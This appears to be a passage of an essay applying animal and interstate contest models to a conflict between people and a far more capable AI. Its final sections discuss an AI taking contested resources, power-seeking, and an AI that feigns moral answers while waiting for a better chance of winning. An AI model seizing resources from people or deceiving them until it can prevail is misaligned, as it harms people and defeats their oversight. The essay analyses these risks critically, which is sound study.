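A weaker animal may attack even if it is not desperate and has not misjudged its chances. Morrell, Lindström and Ruxton (2005), in *Why are small males aggressive?*, modelled two animals that both know the probability p that the smaller one would win a fight. Each can attack, display and hit back if attacked, or retreat and perhaps find an uncontested resource elsewhere. A fight has the same cost for both animals, whoever wins, and retreating under attack has a smaller cost.

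If the larger animal attacks, the smaller one should fight back when its chance of finding an uncontested resource is below

p − (cost of fighting − cost of retreating under attack)/V.

Suppose V is 1, the cost of fighting is 0.1 and the cost of retreating under attack is 0.05. At p = 0.4, the smaller animal fights back if its chance of finding something elsewhere is below 0.35. At p = 0.01, that threshold falls to −0.04, so the animal retreats even if it has no chance of finding anything else. Morrell and colleagues therefore say that the smaller animal's chance of winning must be "less than, but close to, a half" for it to match its larger opponent's aggression.

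This appears to contradict Grafen, whose desperados fight with hardly any chance of winning, but the two models treat the losses from fighting differently. Morrell and colleagues assume a fixed loss, whatever the animal's prospects. Grafen measures the loss in future offspring, so an animal that expects none has nothing to lose, and even a 1 percent chance of winning is worth taking. Whether a vastly outmatched party fights therefore depends on whether it still has something to lose.

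In the same model, the smaller animal can be the more aggressive of the two, so that it displays and the larger one leaves. This happens when resources are so plentiful that the larger animal would do better to look for another than to dispute this one. If an animal loses the equivalent of a tenth of the resource's value by displaying and three tenths by fighting, the larger animal can give way at p = 0.4 once its chance of finding another resource is above 50 percent. At p = 0.01, that chance has to be above 89 percent. A possible example is the snow bunting, in which older males retreat from younger ones in disputes over food. The usual outcome, in which the smaller animal retreats, is also stable under these conditions, so the larger animal will not necessarily be the one to leave.

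This restraint can persist even when one side is vastly stronger, but the weaker side does little to cause it. The stronger animal leaves because it can replace what it gives up.

Some small animals do not seem to weigh their chances or the value of the prize before fighting. Svensson, Lehtonen and Wong (2012), in *A High Aggression Strategy for Smaller Males*, put intruders in front of male desert gobies guarding nests. Smaller residents attacked sooner and more intensely than larger ones. The intruder's size, whether absolute or relative to the resident's, made no difference. Neither did recent exposure to receptive females, which should have made the nest more valuable. Svensson and colleagues concluded that the fish seemed to follow set strategies instead of conditional ones. A rule that ignores the opponent's size could keep an animal fighting however badly outmatched it was, although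 natural selection would act against the rule if such contests were common and harmful.

### The paradox of power

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

The argument depends on how fighting effort turns into success. If the two sides make efforts s₁ and s₂, the ratio form of the contest success function gives the first side a chance of winning, or a share of the prize, of

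s₁ᵐ/(s₁ᵐ + s₂ᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive the conflict is. At m = 1 (the Tullock contest), a side that puts in twice as much effort as its opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. At m = 4, the same advantage gives it sixteen-to-one odds.

Suppose one side has 60 units of resources and the other has 40. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and they split their combined output according to the formula, with m = 1. Moving a unit from production to fighting reduces total output by one unit whichever side does it, and if both are fighting equally hard, it wins either side the same extra share. Both therefore put 25 units into fighting, which is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. Together they produce 50 units and get 25 each. The poorer side started with 40 percent of the resources and ended with half the output,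 but it would have been better off if neither had fought and each had kept what it made.

In a more extreme case, the richer side has 100 and the poorer side 1. The poorer side puts everything into fighting, and the result depends on m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side spends on fighting | Poorer side's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.8% |

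When one side is a hundred times richer, the poorer side starts with about 1 percent of the combined resources. If m, the decisiveness of conflict, is 1, the poorer side ends up with ten times that share. This gain shrinks as m rises, and by m = 4 the poorer side ends up with a smaller share than it started with. Hirshleifer likewise found that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough.

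A hundredfold advantage in wealth is therefore not always a vast mismatch in the sense used here. At m = 1, the richer side's chance of winning is only 0.9, because it finds production more profitable than a larger army. At m = 4, the paradox has disappeared and the richer side's chance reaches 0.99.

Superior fighting ability can remove the paradox even at m = 1. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* consider two nations that compete for a prize outside their borders. If both fight equally well and each has the resources to spend a quarter of the prize's value, both spend that amount and gain equally, however rich one of them is. If each unit of the richer nation's effort instead counts λ times as much as its rival's, and the poorer nation still has the resources for its best level of effort, the richer nation gains λ² times as much as the poorer one. The paradox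 concerns how much a side is willing to spend, but that willingness helps the poorer nation little when its spending has almost no effect. At λ = 100, its expected gain is about a hundredth of 1 percent of the prize.

Contests for office can be fiercer than either calculation suggests. Mehlum and Moene (2016) find in *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry* that unequal power may magnify conflict when challengers can replace incumbents. A challenger that wins gets the incumbent's position as well as the immediate prize, and an incumbent that loses has to fight the next contest as the challenger. Both therefore have more at stake, much like Kokko's owners and non-owners. A side that could never take over the stronger position would lack this extra reason to fight.

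### Threats between states

States often refuse demands from much stronger opponents. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) examines compellent threats, which use the prospect of force to make another state do something, such as hand over territory. Sechser observed that states typically aim these threats at much weaker opponents, and that the threats often fail. If yielding were as easy for states as it is in the animal models, the threats should nearly always work.

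Sechser attributes this resistance to concern for reputation. A state that gives in may look like an easy target, so it stands to lose more than the thing it concedes. A challenger that understands this can ask for less or offer something in return, and then even a target that cares about its reputation will accept. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate this further loss and to offer too little.

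A stronger challenger's threats could also fail more often because it has less to lose from war and so may demand more. Suppose a target would certainly accept a demand for 20 and has a 60 percent chance of accepting a demand for 50, and that refusal means war. If war is worth −40 to the challenger, demanding 50 has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14, so it asks for 20. If the challenger is so strong that war is worth 30 to it, demanding 50 has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42, so it asks for 50 and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

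The target also has to consider what happens after it concedes, because a very strong challenger can easily make further demands. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that coercion needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat, and that the promise's credibility depends on the challenger's power and its reputation for restraint.

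Suppose a weak state has assets worth 100 and a one in ten chance of keeping them all in a war that would cost it 5, win or lose. It would lose everything if defeated, so war is worth 5 to it on average. If a stronger state demands 20 and will then stop, the weak state concedes and keeps 80. If the weak state expects the demands to continue until nothing is left, conceding is worth 0 and it fights. If its chance of winning is only one in a hundred, war is worth −4, so it gives in even to endless demands. Distrust therefore has the same limit at extreme odds as the desperado effect. The weak state would fight at those odds only if the last demand left it with something worse than the loss of its assets, such as mass killing or enslavement.

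Sechser illustrates his argument with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Moscow demanded Finnish territory, Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Finland inflicted heavy losses and remained independent, but the peace of March 1940 cost it more land than Moscow had first demanded. Finland's fear of further demands was reasonable, since Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in 1939 and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year. So resistance may have served Finland well even though its army failed to deter the invasion.

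It is harder to establish how often the weak resist. A critical post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva pointed out odd patterns in results based on Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset. States with less conventional military power relative to their opponents were more likely to make successful threats, and so were states without nuclear weapons. Threats also succeeded more often against nuclear-armed states than against others. The post's objection was that these findings, taken at face value, would make military weakness an asset in coercion.

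Such patterns may arise because the data leave out the easiest cases. Suppose a powerful state wants concessions from a hundred weaker ones, and ninety comply before it threatens them. It threatens the other ten, and four give in. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 40 percent, although 94 of the hundred states complied. Counts of wars between unequal sides similarly omit weaker states that yield without fighting, so they can show how outmatched states fare once they fight, but not how often being outmatched leads a state to fight.

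### What a vastly weaker side needs in order to deter

A weaker side that would lose a fight can still deter an attack if winning would do the stronger side more harm than the prize is worth, and the stronger side knows this before it attacks. In the running example at x = 0.99, a fight is worth 9.7 to the stronger side, so the weaker side can deter an attack by reliably inflicting additional damage worth more than 9.7. A one in ten chance of inflicting additional damage worth more than 97 would also be enough.

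Threatening to destroy the prize is less effective. If the weaker side could ruin half of it before losing, the stronger side would still expect a payoff of 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 20 = 4.75. The weaker side would have to ruin about 98 percent of the prize to make the attack unprofitable, unless destroying it also harmed the attacker.

Females of two species of parasitoid wasp in the genus *Goniozus* fight over the caterpillars their young feed on. A wasp that has just lost a bout sometimes releases a chemical known to kill fruit flies, which may serve as a weapon. *Volatile Chemical Emission as a Weapon of Rearguard Action* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Dai and colleagues, 2017) models the chemical as a way to force a second round. In the model, it reduces both wasps' strength by a percentage, and the winner's by at least as much as the loser's. Only losers above a certain strength use it, and none do if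 the toll of fighting is high enough. In the experiments behind the model, most of the wasps that released the chemical went on to lose the contest.

Such a weapon helps little in a mismatch. If the winner has a strength of 0.9 and the loser 0.1, a chemical that halves the winner's strength without harming the loser still leaves the winner 4.5 times as strong. The chemical would have to remove eight ninths of the winner's strength to make them equal. A vastly weaker side needs a weapon, such as a nuclear warhead, whose effect does not shrink with its user's strength.

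Such a weapon also has to survive an attack. Suppose the weaker side can inflict damage worth 50, but a surprise attack would destroy the weapon with probability d. The attacker's expected damage from retaliation is then 50(1 − d), which falls below 9.7 once d exceeds about 0.81. Above that probability, the stronger side does better to attack, even though a weapon that survived could do damage worth five times the prize.

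The weaker side must also be willing to use the weapon after it has been attacked, when doing so may no longer benefit it. People's threat to punish a theft in Thompson's model had this problem. Desperation can make the weaker side willing, because a party that has already lost everything has little reason to spare its attacker. But desperation does not provide the means to retaliate, which is why the desperate animal at x = 0.99 fights and still fails to deter.

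Finally, the weaker side must be able to promise that it will not use the weapon if left alone. Cebul and colleagues apply their requirement of credible assurances to deterrence as well as compellence. A desperado with no territory cannot easily make that promise, since peace leaves it with nothing. If the desperado is going to attack anyway, the stronger side gains nothing by holding back and may do better to strike first. A weak party that already has something it wants to keep can deter more easily, because it has its own reason to keep the peace.

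## What animals do when one side is far stronger

Contest models predict that the weaker of two opponents will give way, and that the dispute will be shorter when the gap between them is wider. The first prediction can hold without the second, since an animal can lose reliably and still take a long time to leave. Experiments support the first prediction better than the second.

### Who gives way

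Pigs that meet as strangers often fight for dominance. In *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017) staged contests among 316 young pigs at a Scottish research farm. Two pigs from different litters entered an empty pen from opposite sides, and one won when the other retreated and did not hit back for a minute. The pigs' weights differed by less than 5 percent in some pairs and by more than 20 percent in others. The pigs had one contest at 10 weeks of age and another, against a new opponent, at 13 weeks.

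In the first round, 39 percent of the unequal pairs of pigs and 37 percent of the matched pairs settled the contest without a fight. In the second round, 74 percent of the unequal pairs and 50 percent of the matched pairs did. None of the pigs had fought a stranger before the first round, so they may have had to learn what a heavier opponent could do to them. They were also three weeks older in the second round, and Camerlink and colleagues could not separate the effect of age from that of experience.

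The weight gap did not significantly affect how long contests lasted or how many wounds the pigs received. The results therefore gave some support to the first prediction and none to the second.

Winners had 32 skin lesions on average and losers 61, which casts doubt on the assumption that winners come away unhurt. In the first round, heavier losers left more wounds on the winner, whatever the winner weighed. A loser's ability to injure the winner therefore depended on its own strength, which suggests that a very weak opponent would do little harm.

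In other species, too, the larger animal usually wins. Horned aphids butt each other over feeding sites. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* reports that the older and larger aphid won 50 of the 60 contests between aphids of different age classes. *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale* found that the larger zebrafish won 20 of 25 fights. In *Size-Dependent Agonistic Interaction Patterns in Juvenile Male Swimming Crabs (Portunus trituberculatus)*, the crabs fought least intensely when the largest size class met the smallest, and smaller crabs tended to avoid larger rivals.

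The aphids and zebrafish with a size advantage won about four contests in five. In a vast mismatch, the stronger side would win 99 in 100, so any claim about extreme inequality extends the trend well beyond these data.

Size can also be a poor guide to who will win. Dung flies that attack a guarding male are almost always larger than he is, yet Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found that attackers took the female in only 20 to 25 percent of struggles. The guard has the advantage of already gripping her, and on average he has more to gain from keeping her than the attacker does from taking her. Relative size still mattered, since attackers gave up sooner when the guard was larger relative to them.

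Mantis shrimps are a stranger exception. They live in cavities in coral rubble and threaten intruders with their claws. A shrimp that has just moulted is too soft to fight. According to American Scientist, Eldridge Adams and Roy Caldwell observed that moulting shrimps threatened more often than hard-shelled ones and often drove off much stronger intruders. An intruder can't see whether the resident has moulted, so it may give up a home it could easily have taken.

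In the model built to explain this, threatening makes a resident more vulnerable if the intruder attacks anyway. The strongest residents threaten because they would probably win, and the weakest because they have no other way to keep the cavity, while residents of intermediate strength don't threaten. The weak residents' bluff would stop working if intruders could tell soft shrimps from hard ones.

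### How long contests last

The early tests of whether contests shorten as the gap in strength grows were done on fish. Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, paired members of a small cichlid species that differed markedly in weight. Enquist had helped devise the sequential assessment game, in which opponents learn their relative strength bout by bout. As the game predicts, when the weights were closer, fights lasted longer and the fish were more likely to move from tail beating to mouth wrestling.

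Koops and Grant (1993) tested the sequential assessment game over a wider range of weight ratios in *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests*. The heavier fish weighed between 1.02 and 4.86 times as much as the lighter one. Contests followed a regular sequence of side-on display, biting, mouth wrestling and circling, and were shorter when the weights were further apart. But when a pair went on to the next phase, the phase they had just finished took about the same time whatever the weight ratio.

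The game also predicts that a large gap will end the contest in an earlier phase without hurrying the fish through the phases they complete. Several other models predict that unequal contests will be short, so the finding about phases is better evidence for the game. Still, the phases overlapped, and contest length varied in ways the game did not explain.

A short contest between unequal animals does not necessarily mean that either has judged the other. Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The mismeasure of animal contests*, showed that contests can be shorter between more unequal animals even when each animal attends only to its own condition. Suppose every animal has a strength between 0 and 10 and leaves after that many minutes, whoever it is facing. The weaker animal's strength then sets the length of the contest. A contest between strengths 9 and 8 lasts eight minutes, while contests between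 9 and 2 and between 3 and 2 both last two minutes. An observer who compared only the first two contests would see that the wider gap went with the shorter contest, and could wrongly conclude that the weaker animal had recognised a superior opponent.

The false pattern can be strong. If no animal assesses its rival, strengths are spread evenly over the range, and pairs form at random, the correlation between the gap in strength and the length of the contest is −0.5. The gap then appears to explain a quarter of the variation in length. Taylor and Elwood concluded that many studies reporting an effect of the gap might really have measured the effect of the weaker animal's strength.

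Analysing winners and losers separately avoids this problem. If animals judge only themselves, contests should last longer when the loser is stronger, and the winner's strength should have little effect of its own. If they judge each other, contests should still last longer when the loser is stronger, but they should also be shorter when the winner is stronger. In zebrafish, the correlation between size gap and fight length was −0.47, close to the value for the invented population. But when the researchers analysed the larger and smaller fish separately, they found that fights were shorter when the larger fish was bigger, which pure self-assessment does not predict.

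Even that result may instead arise because a strong winner injures its rival quickly, so the rival reaches the point of giving up sooner without ever comparing their strength. *What Determines the Duration of War?* makes this point about both wars between states and fights between animals. Separate analysis can therefore rule out mutual assessment more easily than it can prove it.

### Marden's damselflies

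The damselflies Jim Marden studied are the clearest case of one prediction holding while the other fails. Males dispute mating territories in long aerial contests, and their strength depends largely on how much fat they carry. Marden and Jonathan Waage staged contests between males with unequal fat reserves. According to American Scientist, the weaker male eventually conceded in more than 90 percent of them, but a larger difference in reserves did not make the contest shorter.

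A male damselfly probably can't see how strong his rival is, because fat is stored inside the body and Marden found no link between a male's fat reserves and his length or wingspan. Each male may simply decide how much of his own fat to use in the contest.

A model by Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Dugatkin shows how the stronger male could win even if neither adjusts to the other's reserves. Each male is willing to use the same fraction of his own reserves, which is at least half in the stable solution. If one starts with 10 units of fat and the other with 6, and both will use half, the leaner male leaves after using 3. He would lose to any fatter male, and would use the same 3 units even against a rival with 100.

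When Marden later added more contests, the share won by the fatter male fell to 86 percent. In contests longer than 500 seconds, the difference in strength now explained 14 percent of the variation in length, while the loser's remaining reserves explained 29 percent. The second figure favours the model without assessment, but neither factor explains most of the variation, and American Scientist calls the results inconclusive.

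### What the meta-analyses found

Two meta-analyses, which pool many studies, have looked for a rule that holds across species. In *All by myself?* (2019), contests between randomly paired animals lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect. When opponents were matched in strength, stronger pairs fought longer. Both results suggest that most animals base how long they fight on their own condition.

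Massote and colleagues reused part of that dataset and added newer studies, for a final sample of 36 species with 40 measurements for winners and 40 for losers. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect. Self-assessment predicts this pattern, but the researchers had expected animals with dangerous weapons to assess each other, because a long fight could harm such animals most. Among the 14 species without weapons, five appeared to judge only themselves, five appeared to judge each other, and four fitted neither description.

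One explanation Massote and colleagues offer is that armed species have more at stake. A male fig wasp that loses is rarely able to breed, so, much like Grafen's desperados, he has little reason to leave even when his rival is stronger. A damselfly that loses one site can look for another. They also suggest that animals may be unable to gather information about a rival once they are grappling with it.

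About 87 percent of the variation among the measurements behind these averages was more than sampling error would produce. Nearly all of that came from differences between samples, and almost none from differences between species. Individual species can still depart from the general result. Green and Patek (2018), in *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, concluded that mantis shrimps trading ritual blows do assess each other. Killifish seem to compare themselves with a rival while displaying and to stop once they fight. Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) argue that one animal may shift between self-assessment and mutual assessment during a contest. The data are so thin that Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023), in *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, say that experimental verification of contest models "remains elusive".

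The prediction about escalation was better supported than the one about contest length. *All by myself?* found that animals escalated less when the gap in strength was larger, although this result varied more than the others. Contest theory's main claim that unequal opponents fight less still holds, but it is unclear how the weaker animal comes to leave.

When a gap grows because the stronger side improves, the weaker side's response depends on how it decides to leave. If it compares itself with its rival, it will give way sooner. If it attends only to its own condition, its behaviour won't change.

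### Groups that outnumber their victims

In all these contests the loser could leave and the winner had no further use for it, but neither is guaranteed when animals fight in groups. Green, Briffa and Cant report in *Assessment during Intergroup Contests* that deaths are more common in contests between groups than between two individuals. Group size is the best-supported single measure of a group's fighting ability, but a smaller wolf pack can beat a larger one if it has more males.

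Numbers also affect how many fighters the winning side loses. Green and colleagues describe two laws that Frederick Lanchester derived during the First World War. Under the linear law, the larger side sends forward only as many fighters as it faces. If all the fighters are equally good, both sides lose them at the same rate, so a side of eight that destroys a single opponent can expect to lose one fighter. Under the square law, everyone fights at once, and a side of A fighters that destroys a side of B is left with √(A² − B²). A side of two that destroys a single opponent then loses 0.27 of a fighter on average, and a side of eight loses 0.06.

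Lanchester's reasoning about armies with long-range weapons also applies to animals that can surround and hold a victim. It is the basis of the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which the primatologist Richard Wrangham set out in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999). Chimpanzee communities defend territories against their neighbours, and their members travel in parties whose size changes through the day. A large party may therefore come across a neighbour on his own. Wrangham proposed that killing evolves where groups are hostile and attackers sometimes outnumber a victim so heavily that they run little risk.

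In the simple contest models, the party would not kill him. He would run away and leave them the fruit tree. Wrangham's hypothesis adds a benefit that those models leave out, since a dead neighbour cannot take part in later disputes over territory. Suppose his death is worth 2 to the attackers, and a failed attack loses them 20. At x = 0.6 an attack is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 20 = −6.8. At x = 0.9 it is worth −0.2, and at x = 0.99 it is worth 1.8. In this example a wider gap in strength leads to killing because it makes an attack less dangerous, while the benefit of his death stays the same.

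An experiment in Uganda's Kibale National Park suggests that chimpanzees take account of numbers. Michael Wilson, Marc Hauser and Wrangham (2001) played the call of a single unfamiliar male through a loudspeaker. Parties with three or more adult males called back loudly and approached together. Smaller parties usually kept quiet and were less likely to approach.

### The record of chimpanzee killings

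Wilson and colleagues gathered five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative (*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, 2014). The records included 152 killings by chimpanzees, in 15 of the 18 communities. Observers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 from evidence such as wounded bodies, and suspected the other 53. The records included one suspected killing by bonobos.

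About two thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on members of other communities. Males made up 92 percent of the attackers and 73 percent of the victims. As Wrangham's hypothesis predicts, the attackers greatly outnumbered their victims, with a median ratio of eight to one.

The ratio describes only the meetings that ended in a death, so it doesn't give the chance that a party of eight will kill a lone stranger. The party may let many others escape. To estimate that chance, a researcher would also need to count the lopsided meetings that ended peacefully, which are much harder to notice than a body. The killings do show that a far stronger side doesn't always hold back.

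Some anthropologists have blamed people for chimpanzee violence. Researchers at several sites once gave chimpanzees food, which drew rivals together, and logging and farming have forced others into smaller areas. These anthropologists see the killing as a response to disturbance, and therefore as weak evidence of what natural selection favoured.

Wilson and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. If human disturbance causes killing, rates should be higher where people had fed the chimpanzees, where the protected area was small, and where observers rated disturbance as high. If killing is an evolved way to compete, rates should depend more on the number of males in a community and on population density. Killing rates varied with both and were unrelated to the measures of human impact. The highest rate was at Ngogo in Kibale, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had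 ever fed the animals. Observers recorded no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site people had changed most.

Eighteen communities is a small sample, and a disturbance rating can miss a local event that mattered. In *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023), the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson rejects the conclusion, going through the sites one by one and arguing that human impact explains much of the killing. But a general link between disturbance and killing should have appeared in the comparison between sites, and it did not.

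The benefit Wrangham proposed also has some direct support. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler (2010) reported that the Ngogo chimpanzees killed many of their neighbours over a decade and then enlarged their territory by about 22 percent, mostly where the killings had taken place. This timing is what one would expect if the killings had weakened the neighbours' defence, but it doesn't prove that they caused the expansion.

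A large imbalance therefore leads to different outcomes in cichlids and chimpanzees, for two reasons. First, a beaten cichlid can swim away, while a lone chimpanzee surrounded by eight attackers may be unable to escape. Second, in the models the winning cichlid gets everything at stake once the loser leaves, while chimpanzees that let a rival live would later face a stronger group than if they had killed him.

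### People and wild animals

People outmatch nearly every other large animal, but contests explain only a small part of the harm people do to wildlife. Some real contests do occur: a farmer may shoot a leopard that keeps taking goats, or an elephant may drive a family out of their field.

In its 2019 *Global Assessment*, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) ranked the direct causes of damage to nature. Changes in how people use land and sea came first. The direct taking of plants and animals, through hunting, fishing and logging, came second, ahead of climate change, pollution and invasive species. IPBES estimated that about a million species faced extinction, many within decades.

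More recent figures show the same pattern. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* put deforestation at 10.9 million hectares a year between 2015 and 2025, an area about the size of Bulgaria. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, counted 48,646 threatened species among the 172,620 it had assessed, or 28 percent, although the assessed species are not a random sample of all life. It also reported that 61 percent of bird species had declining populations.

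Yielding protects these animals much less than it protects a weak stag. A deer that runs from a hunter gives up nothing he wants, because he wants the deer itself. A forest bird can yield to loggers by moving elsewhere in the forest, but only while some forest remains. A common rule of thumb in ecology is that the number of species in a region is proportional to its area raised to a power of about 0.25. By this rule, if people clear 90 percent of a forest, the remaining tenth will eventually support only about 56 percent of the original species (0.1 to the power 0.25), and the other 44 percent will disappear even if nobody attacks them directly.

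This is the strongest evidence from nature that a far stronger party can do great harm to a weaker one without wishing to. The amount of harm depends mainly on how much the two need the same things. Brennan-Marquez was right that people ignore most species, but a species is safe when ignored only if nobody wants its habitat.

The stronger side has also held back for reasons other than fear. Whales could not have stopped modern whaling fleets, yet in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. It did so partly because many people had come to care about whales, and partly because whalers had killed so many of the large species that stopping meant giving up less profit. Humpbacks have since recovered strongly.

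We cannot infer from this how an AI would treat people. Humans need food, timber and somewhere to live because of their biology, while an AI's needs would depend on its goals and how people built it. Developers can also try to influence what an AI values, whereas wild animals had no say in what humans would value. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a lack of hostility is not enough to keep the weaker side safe.

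Species that people neither use nor displace often fare well. Those with large ranges in places too cold, dry or deep for farming may be affected by people mainly through pollution and climate change. The scaly-foot snail lives on hot vents more than two kilometres down in the Indian Ocean, where people left it alone for most of human history. In 2019 the IUCN listed it as endangered because mining companies had become interested in the metals around the vents.

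## Whether these results carry over to AI systems

Biologists built the contest models to explain animals, so the models take several facts about animals for granted:

- Contestants gain and lose offspring, or the chance of having them.
- Natural selection has shaped each side's strategy over a great many contests.
- An individual can be the stronger side in one contest and the weaker side in another.
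- The two sides dispute one resource at a time.
- The loser can go elsewhere.
- Both sides can see which of them is stronger.

None of these assumptions clearly holds between people and a far more capable AI. Some of the failures make a peaceful outcome less likely, or worse for people. Others remove the AI's reason to compete. A few make little difference, because the prediction depends on comparing gains and losses, which any capable agent could do.

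### Which predictions need biology

An AI doesn't reproduce as animals do, so V and D have to measure something else, such as progress towards a goal. The algebra stays the same whatever units V and D share. But reproduction also gives both contestants something to win and something to lose. *Instrumental succession* notes that natural selection has tied the intermediate goals of organisms to reproduction. A stag can therefore almost always use another mate, and death ends his chances of having more offspring. An AI may have no use for more of the contested resource, and its destruction may not end progress towards its goal.

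With V = 10 and D = 20, a fight at x = 0.6 is worth −2 to the stronger animal. If an AI has backups, so that losing sets it back by only 1, the same fight is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 to it, and retaliation that would deter an animal does not deter the AI. But if the resource is useless to the AI, V is 0 and a fight is not worthwhile however strong the AI is.

Evolutionary stability describes a population that has met the same kind of contest many times. Humanity and a far more capable AI might have only one serious contest. Near parity, the lack of earlier contests would make the outcome hard to predict, because the ordinary rule and the paradoxical one can both be stable there, and Maynard Smith and Parker relied on a population's history to choose between them.

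When one side is vastly stronger, the history hardly matters. At x = 0.99, the stronger side does better by escalating no matter what the weaker side does, and a weaker side that understands this yields. This part of contest theory is plain cost-benefit reasoning and carries over to AI most easily. It predicts that people would give way and the AI would take the resource, if the AI wants it and gives no weight to people's losses.

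Many animals go from being the weaker side to being the stronger side as they grow, but people facing a far more capable AI would be the weaker side every time. They would still do better to yield, but the AI would have less reason to agree to limits on what the winner can take. Suppose that when the stronger side takes a resource, it gains 10 and the weaker side loses 30. If each side had an even chance of being the stronger one next time, each would lose 10 per contest on average, so both would be better off with a rule against taking. An AI that expected always to be the stronger side would gain 10 each time by rejecting the rule.

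Studying one resource at a time leaves out how winning one contest affects the next. At x = 0.6, a single fight is worth −2 to the stronger side. But suppose the prize is computing power, and winning it would raise the AI's chance in one later contest to 0.9, where a fight is worth 7. The first fight is then worth −2 + 0.6 × 7 = 2.2, so the AI attacks. Links between resources can also prevent a fight. If fighting over one resource would end trade worth more than 9.7 to the AI, it would do better not to fight even at x = 0.99. An attack is therefore less of a concern while people have something else the AI would rather buy.

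A cichlid that loses a fight can swim away, but people have only one planet to live on. Moving to a rival AI's territory would help them only while some rival treated them better. Whether they can bear to yield therefore depends on how much the AI leaves them. If it leaves them almost nothing, they may fight as Grafen's desperados do, but without deterring the AI.

People may also be unable to see how strong an AI is. A stag can judge a rival by its roar, but an AI's strength might depend on things an opponent can't see, such as how many copies it can run or which security flaws it knows about. Suppose people thought an AI would win only three fights in ten. With V = 10 and D = 20, they would value a fight at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and would fight rather than yield. If the AI's true chance of winning were 0.99, the fight would be worth −19.7 to them. People could also make the opposite mistake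 and yield to a weak system that looked strong, as intruders do with a freshly moulted mantis shrimp.

### Whether an AI would want anything for itself

Every calculation in which an AI attacks assumes that its V is positive. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) argues that this assumption comes from biology. Every intelligent being we know evolved, so people expect intelligence to come with self-preservation and competition for resources. He calls this expectation the creature frame and proposes instead to treat AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

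His main argument is that natural selection rewards organisms for surviving, while training a machine-learning model does not reward it for continuing to exist. An organism that fails to survive and reproduce passes nothing on, so organisms' abilities all evolved alongside a need to keep themselves going. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors on tasks, and even a poor intermediate version supplies information that improves the next one. Unlike an organism, an AI doesn't have to persist, reproduce or act on its own initiative. A single service may call on dozens of models for a moment each, leaving no lasting entity that could own a resource or be the other side in a contest.

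Drexler says language models learn from human writing how people seek power and survival, and can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. He accepts instrumental convergence for systems that act on final goals, but objects to applying it to all intelligent systems. Carlsmith makes a similar point in his prerequisites for power-seeking. Drexler proposes instead to divide large projects so that some systems draft plans, others evaluate them, people choose, and further systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources.

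Drexler adds that pessimists bear the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only some designs that stay under control. That is fair if the question is whether safe designs are possible, but a single powerful system of the wrong kind might be enough to put people in danger, and some developers want systems that can run a company on their own. So his argument removes the presumption that V is positive, but it can't guarantee that V will be zero in the systems people choose to build.

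The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers agents that do have goals. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Such agents would therefore seek power.
- They would seek so much of it that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, and evidence for the other claims does not establish it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

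Thorstad's objection concerns w, the weight that the stronger side gives to the weaker side's losses. The claim about catastrophe requires either a very small w, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, or a V large enough to outweigh the weighted losses, which he calls rapid swamping. An AI with slightly mistaken values might be far from meeting either condition. His example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

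Thorstad thinks the evidence for such extreme errors is weak. In one well-known case, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and collected them while ignoring the chests. But that was a simple system, and Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions too well to make comparable mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what people would find monstrous. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do with real power, because an AI that was waiting for a better chance of winning would give the same answer.

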